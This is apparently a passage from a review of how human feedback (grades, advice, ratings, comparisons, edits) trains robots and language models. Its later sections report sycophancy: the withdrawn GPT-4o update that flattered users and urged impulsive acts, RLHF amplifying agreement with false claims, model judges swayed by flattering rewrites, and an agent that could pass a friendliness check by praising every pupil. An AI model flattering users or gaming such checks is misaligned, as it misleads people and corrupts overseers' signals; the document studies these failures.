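The two rewards for the robot at the door and the table show that a low correlation can be harmless. For the four possible steps, the original rewards were 0, −1, 2 and 0, and the shaped rewards were 0, 1, 0 and −4. If each step counts equally, the correlation between them is about −0.03, so they look unrelated. Yet under both, the robot does best by walking to the table and staying there.

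Conversely, a reward model can correlate perfectly with the true reward and still lead to bad behaviour. On the way to the table, a step onto bare floor earns −1 and a step onto the rug −4. Suppose a reward model scores both steps 2 points too high, at +1 and −2. Its correlation with the true reward is still 1, because adding a constant doesn't change a correlation. But the robot now earns a point for every step on the bare floor, so it will wander around and never deliver the cup.

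These examples don't establish what happened with the humanoid or Ant. Another possible cause is that the researchers calculated the correlation on a fixed set of clips, while a learning agent may reach situations unlike any of them. In either case, a study that compares signals only by the accuracy of the reward model could rank them in the wrong order. Researchers have to train the agent to check the ranking.

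### Ratings against comparisons

A rating is a grade on a scale with several levels, such as "bad", "fine" and "good". Supporters of ratings argue that they carry more information than comparisons, and that a comparison can't express that both attempts were terrible. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, make this case and propose a method called R4 that learns from ratings without treating them as exact amounts of reward:

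1. The teacher rates many trajectories.
2. The agent picks one trajectory from each level.
3. Its reward model predicts the return of each one, and the agent ranks them by these predictions, starting from 0 for the lowest.
4. It compares each trajectory's rank with its rating, and adjusts the reward model to reduce the average squared difference.

An ordinary ranking changes in jumps, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the model. R4 therefore uses a smoothed ranking that changes gradually with the predictions.

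Suppose the teacher rates the straight route 0, the detour 1 and the edge 2. A model with $w = 5$ predicts returns of −19, −10 and −11, so it ranks the detour above the edge. With exact ranks, its error is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\big[(0-0)^2 + (2-1)^2 + (1-2)^2\big] = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

A model with $w = 3$ ranks all three correctly and has an error of 0. So does any model with $w$ between 2 and 4, because only the order matters.

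Kharyal and colleagues prove that this holds in general if the ratings contain no errors and the model can represent the teacher's reward function. The reward functions with the lowest error are then exactly those that give every trajectory in a higher level a higher return than every trajectory in a lower one. An earlier method by White and colleagues instead pulled all the trajectories in a level towards the same predicted return. If the teacher calls both an excellent trip and a decent one "good", that method pushes their predicted returns together, so it can rule out her real reward function.

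Because R4 uses only the order of the ratings, it also doesn't have to fit widely varying numbers. The poor results that Christiano and colleagues got from exact scores are therefore not evidence against using ratings this way.

Ratings can also imply many comparisons. If a teacher spreads 100 ratings evenly over four levels, there are $6 \times 25 \times 25 = 3{,}750$ pairs in which one trajectory has a higher rating than the other, whereas 100 comparisons directly cover only 100 pairs. But she has to keep the same standard throughout. If "good" was easier to earn at the start, many of the 3,750 pairs will be wrong. Pref-GUIDE compares grades only within short periods for this reason.

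Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 on six simulated movement tasks against White and colleagues' method and three methods that learn from comparisons. Agents trained with R4 learned significantly faster than all the others in three tasks and reached higher final returns in four. The simulated teacher was allowed the same number of ratings as comparisons. Since each comparison involves two clips, a person would have had to watch twice as many clips to give the comparisons.

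However, the simulated ratings came directly from the true returns, so their standard was constant, unlike that of human raters. R4 also asked for more feedback at the start and deliberately mixed promising clips with poor ones, while the other methods kept their usual settings. Kharyal and colleagues tested whether these differences explained R4's lead. The other methods did worse with R4's schedule, and in two of three tasks R4 did about as well without its own schedule and choice of clips.

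Eight people also rated clips of simulated robots, 100 for each task. They chose how many rating levels to use, and used between 4 and 12. Some put only one clip in a level, and clips with similar true returns often got different ratings. R4 still learned faster and reached higher returns than the earlier rating method. On average, the raters scored their workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

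The participants gave no comparisons, so the study can't show whether comparisons would have been harder to give or would have taught the agent less. On that question, Kharyal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by White and colleagues, in which people taught more successfully and with less mental effort using ratings than using comparisons. This conflicts with the common assumption that comparisons are easier, an assumption Christiano and colleagues did not test in a controlled study.

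### When mixing helps

If different signals have different weaknesses, an agent might do best by using several. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* tried the simplest way to combine them, training a reward model for each of the six signals and averaging their predictions. A second version gave more weight to the more certain models.

Combining the signals gave mixed results. For a two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah, the combination matched the best single signal. For a walking robot, it did no better than the average single signal and sometimes did worse. In preliminary experiments, selected combinations beat all six signals together.

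Averaging can let one badly wrong model outweigh several that are right. Suppose three models estimate the penalty for the rug at 2, 3 and 3, each of which would correctly lead the robot to take the edge. A fourth model misinterprets the teacher's signal and estimates it at 12. The average is 5, so the robot takes the detour. Weighting by certainty helps only if the wrong model has low certainty, and a model that misinterprets its signal may have very high certainty.

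Baur and colleagues' method, which fits one reward model to several signals at once, coped better with one faulty signal, unless that signal was the demonstrations. The two studies used different tasks and signals, so they don't show that fitting one model is always better than averaging several. QuickLAP suggests another reason some mixtures work. Its robot uses a spoken remark to decide which part of a push to ignore, which it could not do by averaging two separate reward models.

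*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* notes that earlier work by Ibarz and colleagues and by Bıyık and colleagues collected demonstrations and comparisons in separate phases. If the signals are fixed in advance and the agent multiplies their probabilities, their order doesn't affect its conclusions. The order matters when early signals affect which questions come later. Suppose a teacher who never errs demonstrates the edge, which puts $w$ between 1 and 4. The robot no longer needs to ask her to compare the edge with either of the other routes. It can instead ask her to compare the detour with the straight route to learn whether $w$ is above 2.

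Starting with demonstrations also helps because a robot that can't yet do the task produces pairs of failures, and a teacher may have little useful to say about which is better. Coroiu and colleagues describe a similar split in robotics, with demonstrations used to learn a new task quickly and ratings or preferences used to refine it. Several systems in their review trained in simulation before anyone gave them feedback, for much the same reason.

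### What counts as equal

Two signals can be compared fairly only if something about them is the same, and the studies made different choices:

| Study | Signals compared | What was equal | What could differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bignold and colleagues | grades and advice | task, explanation, time to respond, number of keys | number of signals, when to stop |
| Krening and Feigh | grades and advice | people, game, underlying learning method | how the agent used each signal, training time |
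| Coroiu and colleagues | requested and volunteered grades | question, task, 15-minute limit | number and timing of grades |
| *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* | six simulated signals | number of pieces of feedback | effort and information per piece |
| Kharyal and colleagues | simulated ratings and comparisons | number of ratings or pairs | number of clips to watch, choice of clips |

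Counting signals is the easiest choice, but it ignores that a careful correction takes more effort than a key press. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, so 10,000 comparisons would take 8 to 14 hours. To give 10,000 corrections, someone would have to take control and do better than the agent each time.

Bignold and colleagues point out that advice carries up to $\log_2 n$ bits if there are $n$ actions, so picking one of eight actions can convey three bits, while a yes-or-no grade conveys at most one. But in their own experiment, students could advise only "left" or "right", so a key press carried at most one bit with either signal. The advisers' lead in accuracy therefore can't have come from a richer set of answers. The experiment also left out one of the main advantages of advice, along with the extra work of choosing between many actions.

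The rug shows how the choice can reverse a ranking. With an unreliable teacher ($\beta = 0.5$), asking for the best route gave the robot 0.27 bits, and asking whether the detour beats the straight route gave it 0.44. Now suppose that she answers the first question by driving the robot along the route, at one second per step. Given how often she picks each route, this takes about 7 seconds on average. To compare the other two routes she has to watch a trip of 4 seconds and one of 10. If driving is also twice as tiring per second as watching, there are three possible results:

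| What is equal | Showing the best route | Comparing the detour with the straight route |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.27 bits | **0.44 bits** |
| One second | **0.038 bits** | 0.031 bits |
| The effort of one second of watching | 0.019 bits | **0.031 bits** |

The comparison is more valuable per answer and per unit of effort, while the demonstration is more valuable per second. If the two recordings played side by side, the comparison would take 10 seconds instead of 14 and would be more valuable on all three measures. These numbers cover only the first question, and both signals become less valuable as the robot learns.

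The effort a signal takes also depends on how it is collected. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) changed only how a robot finds trajectories for people to compare. The system generates different objectives the person might have, works out what the robot would do under each, and alters the surroundings to make the differences visible. For instance, it might turn grass into gravel to find out which surface a person wants a delivery robot to use. Participants reported less mental work than with earlier ways of choosing comparisons, and the robot learned more accurate rewards from fewer answers. If a study tested badly chosen comparisons against well-designed advice, the poor questions would make comparisons look like a worse signal than they are.

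Robotics researchers still rarely measure effort directly. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 in which people gave feedback to robots and the researchers measured effects on both the people and the robots. Eight counted how many signals people gave, five measured mental load, and one measured how safe people felt. Ten had fewer than 25 participants. For the rug's owner, the most relevant measure might be how good the robot becomes before she loses interest in teaching it, which none of the studies in the table held equal.

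## The three signals in training language models

Researchers developed most of these methods for robots and games, but language models now receive the most human feedback. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the whole answer is a trajectory. A thumbs-up or a rating is a grade. A rewritten answer, or an instruction such as "make it shorter", is action advice. Picking the better of two answers, or preferring a revised draft to the first one, is an improvement judgement.

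Training language models avoids some of the difficulties of training robots. The teacher's reaction time hardly matters, because the answer stays on the screen, and a model can usually write decent answers before anyone grades it. Other difficulties are worse. A thumbs-down on a 300-token answer could be due to any of 300 actions, and a teacher who wants to correct a long answer may have to rewrite much of it.

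### One edit, used three ways

People who use a model to write emails or code often fix its drafts before using them. Developers can collect these edits without hiring anyone, and *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* argues that the edits should be reasonably good because the users need the text themselves. Suppose the rug's owner asks a model for a note to her house-sitter. The model writes "Please keep the robot off the rug", and she changes it to "Please keep the robot on the edge of the rug". If $x$ is her request, $y$ the draft and $y'$ her version, a developer can use the edit in three ways:

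- **As a target to copy.** The model trains to make her version more probable by maximising $\log \pi(y' \mid x)$. This treats the edit as action advice.
- **As a preference pair.** Her version is better than the draft, which is an improvement judgement. The model can learn from the pair directly, without a separate reward model, through a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).
- **As a cost.** She replaced one word and added three, so she made four changes to a draft of seven words, a cost of about 0.57. This is a grade. A second model can learn to predict the cost of any draft, and reinforcement learning can then reduce it.

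DPO maximises

$$\log \sigma\!\left(\eta \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \eta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, $\eta$ is a constant that the designer chooses, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the change in an answer's log-probability in place of its reward.

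The drawback is that the grade is crude. If the owner had changed only "off" to "on", the grade would have been 0.14, even though that one word reverses the instruction.

Copying has a different weakness, which is that the model can only become as good as the edits. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest probability, over all possible drafts, that the user turns a draft into the best possible answer. The paper proves that one round of editing leaves at most a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the distance between what the model writes and what it ideally would write. That is at most 10% if $\gamma$ is 0.9, but could be as much as 90% if $\gamma$ is 0.1. A model that copies the edits perfectly is still left with this distance, however many edits it sees. The guarantee for preference pairs doesn't depend on $\gamma$, because even a small improvement shows which answer is better. It depends on whether the pairs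 cover the kinds of answers the trained model will write.

The researchers tested this with a language model playing the user, who wanted summaries and emails in a particular style for each type of article. A thorough user edited each draft to satisfy all her preferences. A partial user satisfied only a random selection of them each time. The researchers trained models on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, then measured how much a thorough user had to edit 200 new drafts. The numbers are changes per word of draft, so lower is better:

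| Method | Summaries, thorough user | Summaries, partial user | Emails, thorough user | Emails, partial user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copying the edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Copying and pairs together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

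Training models to copy a partial user's summaries produced almost no improvement. Jain and colleagues' robot arm had the same problem when it treated every improved path as the best one, so this finding carries over to language models. Training on preference pairs worked better for the partial user, but with the thorough user's summaries it led to worse results than no training. Models trained on pairs tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the output.

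They did not test reinforcement learning on the cost because it was hard to implement, but the method in the last row uses the cost as a grade. It tries the three trained models on new requests and uses the one whose drafts need the least editing more and more often. Across the four columns, this method was at most about 0.16 behind the best one, while copying was up to 0.58 behind and pairs up to 0.87.

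All these users were simulated. The partial user left some things uncorrected but never made a draft worse or accepted a poor one out of fatigue.

### Grades and advice in a user's reply

Users also give feedback without meaning to teach. Someone who asks the same question again was probably dissatisfied with the answer. If she writes "you should have checked the file first", she also explains what to change. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, separate these two kinds of evidence, which they call evaluative and directive. They tested their method on OpenClaw, an AI agent that does tasks on a user's own computer:

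1. After each reply from the user, a second model judges the agent's last answer several times as good (+1), bad (−1) or unclear (0). The majority verdict is the grade.
2. The judge also decides whether the reply contains a useful correction. If it does, the judge condenses the correction into a short hint.
3. The agent's own model reads the request again with the hint added, and the system checks how the hint changes the probability of each token in the old answer and of its likeliest alternatives.
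4. Training makes tokens more likely if the hint raised their probability and less likely if the hint lowered it. It also makes the answer as a whole more or less likely, according to the grade.

Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of opening its answer with "Done", and the hint about checking the file lowers this to 20%. The log-probability falls by about 1.1. The method caps the size of each change at 1, because a few extreme values could otherwise destabilise training, and then trains the agent to open with "Done" less often. The grade alone could not have shown that this word was the problem.

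Wang and colleagues simulated three users with different wishes. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The table shows how many sessions it took, on average, before the agent satisfied a user's wishes in its first answer three sessions in a row:

| What the agent learned from | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
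|---|---|---|
| Grades and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Grades only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Notes in a memory tool, without training | 14.5 | 15.1 |

In Krening and Feigh's experiments, agents learned faster from advice than from grades. Here the language model learned faster from grades than from hints, even though each hint contains more information. Wang and colleagues point out that every reply the judge scores yields a grade, but only some replies contain a correction. The quality of the hints also mattered. In a test with a larger model, adding randomly chosen hints to the grades was no better than using grades alone (16.1 sessions against 15.8). Choosing the hints that stayed closest to what the model might have written anyway reduced the number of sessions to about 12.5.

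The users' wishes were unusually easy to check. For example, an answer failed the student's test if it contained bold text or numbered lists, and it failed the assistant's test if it was shorter than 100 tokens. When each user had her own model, keeping notes about that user worked as well as training on both signals. So the experiment supports combining grades and advice, but it doesn't show that grades are generally the better signal for language models.

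### When ratings and rankings disagree

A developer who wants judgements rather than corrections has to choose between ratings and comparisons. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, checked whether the two reflect the same opinions. People rated answers from an early chatbot on a scale from 1 to 7 and separately said which of two answers was better, or that they were equal. An answer rated 5 should be preferred to one rated 4, for example. The ratings and preferences agreed in only 40.6% of 500 comparisons.

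Most of this disagreement involves ties. In about 45% of the comparisons, one method produced a tie and the other did not. The two methods favoured opposite answers in only 14.2%. People also disagree when they all use the same method. When three people had compared two answers, a fourth agreed with their verdict only 62.7% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when just one side called a tie.

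Still, some of the disagreement seems to come from the question people were asked. In one example, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one for its density and found the other dull, while people who rated the dense answer marked it down for being dense.

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to new questions, and people judged the picks against answers from a stronger model. The table shows by how many percentage points each reward model raised the chatbot's win rate:

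| Reward model trained on | When people judged by comparing | When people judged by rating |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |

Comparisons appear to be clearly the better training signal when models are tested only with comparisons, but there is hardly any difference when they are tested only with ratings. The researchers had too few human judgements for training, so they used training data from GPT-3.5, a language model, but people did the final judging.

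More recent studies mostly find that comparisons distinguish better between answers. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), people making aesthetic judgements agreed more with one another when they compared than when they rated. Raters used the scale differently. One rater's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme scores ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons avoid this problem because people don't have to decide what each score means.

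Developers now leave much of this judging to language models, which also have trouble with scores. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested whether they can tell if a chatbot uses personal information appropriately. When they compared two answers, they picked the better one 89.0% of the time. When they scored the answers separately, they gave the better one a higher score in only 63.0% of pairs and tied them in 35.9%. *MENLO* (2025) also found that model judges did better when they saw both answers, even though their task was to score each one. But *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference overall between scoring and comparing. Many of its judges gave every answer the same score, but some of those that varied their scores did better by scoring than by comparing.

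### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known failure of grades in a language model happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update made the model's responses noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too focused on pleasing the user. Besides flattering people, they validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

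OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an "early assessment" of the cause. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the problem. Other changes, including some involving the model's memory of its users, may also have contributed, so the episode doesn't show how much harm the thumbs-based reward did by itself.

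The explanation is plausible, though, because a thumbs-up may not reflect the consequences of an answer. Knox and Stone assumed that a teacher's grade already takes consequences into account, but someone who has just been told that her plan to quit her job is brilliant can press thumbs-up long before she finds out whether it was. OpenAI likewise admitted in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

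OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before the release either. It had let a small number of users try the new model, and they seemed to like it. In such trials the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side comparisons and how much people use the model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to give such impressions more weight.

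### Flattery in comparisons and edits

If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, they might also choose the more flattering of two answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. In that analysis, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

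Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, object that agreeing with someone who is right isn't flattery. They had a language model assess both whether users' claims were valid and how strongly the answers agreed with them, in three datasets of comparisons. The "gap" in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one:

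| Dataset | Who compared the answers | Overall gap | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | crowdworkers, as if the requests were their own | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | users of an open website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and much of it appears where agreement is appropriate. But when Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the more agreeable answer won much more often than it lost (+23.4), which is worrying. The annotators for Community Alignment, whose task was designed to capture diverse values, slightly preferred the less agreeable answer in such cases. So comparisons can have the same weakness as thumbs ratings, but its severity depends on who compares the answers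 and what they have to judge.

A small bias in the comparisons can also become a large one in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard goal of training, which is to collect reward without moving too far from the original model. The ideal solution gives each answer the probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\kappa\, r(x,y)}$$

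where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model, $r$ is the learned reward and $\kappa$ sets how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a user states something false, and half of the original model's answers agree with her while the other half correct her. If people prefer the agreeing answers 55% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives those answers about 0.2 more reward. With $\kappa = 1$, the trained model agrees with her 55% of the time. With $\kappa = 5$ it agrees 73% of the time, and with $\kappa = 10$ it agrees 88% of the time. If only 1% of the original answers had agreed with her, $\kappa = 10$ would raise this to only about 7%, so a model that already corrects her reliably is much safer.

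Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases agreement with a false claim exactly when, among the original model's answers, those that agree have a higher average $e^{\kappa r}$ than those that don't. Because the exponential gives extra weight to high rewards, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase agreement even if agreeing answers have lower rewards on average. The proof covers any learned reward, so it applies to thumbs as well as comparisons. To prevent the increase, they subtract from the reward a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop agreement from rising.

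Comparisons may even be more vulnerable than scores, at least when language models do the judging. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which answer in each pair four model judges preferred, then rewrote the losing answer in a flattering tone. On average, the judges switched to the flattering answer in 34.9% of cases when they compared the two directly, but in only 9.7% when they scored each answer separately.

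Part of this difference probably reflects how coarse the scores are. When Tripathi and colleagues gave the judges two answers that followed instructions equally well, the judges tied them in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring, but in only 2% to 7% when comparing. A judge that often gives two answers the same score will overlook a flattering tone, but also real differences, as happened in *PersEvalBench*. These judges were also not the people being flattered, whereas a thumbs-up, which is also a score, usually comes from the person whose plan the model has just praised.

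Edits ought to be less vulnerable to simple flattery. The rug's owner might enjoy hearing that her instructions are clear, but she would delete the compliment from a note to her house-sitter. However, edits don't protect against her mistakes. If the model correctly writes that the rug can't go in the washing machine, and she believes it can, she may change the sentence. Training on that edit, whether as a target, a preference pair or a penalty, then teaches the model to state her false belief.

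Teachers can also explicitly ask for flattery in their advice. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, comments on homework had to be friendly to satisfy the simulated teacher, and they counted as friendly if they contained phrases such as "well done!" An agent could pass this test by praising every pupil, including those who got everything wrong.

### When the model is better than its teacher

Producing a better answer is harder than recognising one, so as models improve, a teacher's corrections should fail before her judgements do. In the theory of learning from edits, this means that $\gamma$ falls towards 0, because she can no longer turn the model's draft into the best answer. The experiments with the partial user suggest that preference pairs would then be the safer choice. But that user knew what she wanted and only left some of it out. A teacher who doesn't understand the answer might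 make it worse, and then the preference pair would be wrong too.

Teachers can judge behaviour well even when they couldn't produce it themselves, as Deep TAMER's beginners did at bowling, but errors in an essay or medical advice may not be visible. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, people sometimes preferred convincingly written sycophantic answers to correct ones. GPT-4o's users liked the model that OpenAI had to withdraw, even though they could read its answers in full.

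In some tasks, the outcome can provide the feedback a teacher would otherwise give. A program that passes its tests can be given a good grade even if the user can't read code, and an error message pointing to a particular line works as advice. Wang and colleagues had a model judge each step of a task from such results. Adding these judgements to a reward for the final outcome raised scores from 0.19 to 0.25 on maths problems that the agent solved with tools, and from 0.31 to 0.33 on tasks in a graphical interface. But tests cover only what someone thought to test, and they don't measure whether the user finds the program pleasant to use.

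An AI system can also write the correction. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback*, using 200 websites that two language models had built. Some of the sites had thousands of lines of code, so an ordinary user could hardly be expected to correct them. Instead, 24 people carried out tasks on the sites while a browser extension recorded their screens, and afterwards they wrote comments.

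A language model watched the recordings and listed the problems it saw, such as signs of confusion. A coding agent then fixed the sites. The researchers inserted its changes into the record of how each site had been built, as if the original model had written the better version from the start, and trained the model to copy this record. For comparison, they repeated the process with the users' written comments, with problems found by an AI agent that tried out the sites, and with problems that another agent found by reading the code. They then had the trained models build 14 new sites and measured what share of 184 tasks an AI agent could complete on them:

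| Source of the corrections | Inkling Small | Qwen 3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.8% | 83.7% |
| Recordings of people using the sites | 84.8% | 90.8% |
| AI agent using the sites | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| People's written comments | 75.5% | 86.4% |
| AI agent reading the code | 71.7% | 83.2% |

The models learned more from people using the sites than from people writing about them. The agent that read the code found by far the most problems, and fixing those problems improved the existing sites at least as much as fixing the problems found by any other source. Yet training on those fixes gave the worst results for both models, so a correction that improves one answer isn't necessarily a good training example.

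People also compared 400 pairs of the new sites without knowing how the models had been trained. The models that learned from recordings received the highest ratings, but their chance of beating the original model in a comparison was only about 51% for Qwen and 54% for Inkling, and the margins of error overlapped. Li and colleagues note that the sources also differed in how many problems they produced. The study shows that people can contribute to corrections they couldn't write themselves, but it doesn't settle which form of help works best.

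AI systems that help produce feedback can also introduce biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as empathy and supportiveness into grading rules for a judge, then trained a small model on the judge's grades. They deliberately picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage flattery. Rules that emphasised these values led to about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rules that played them down. With randomly chosen values, emphasis sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.
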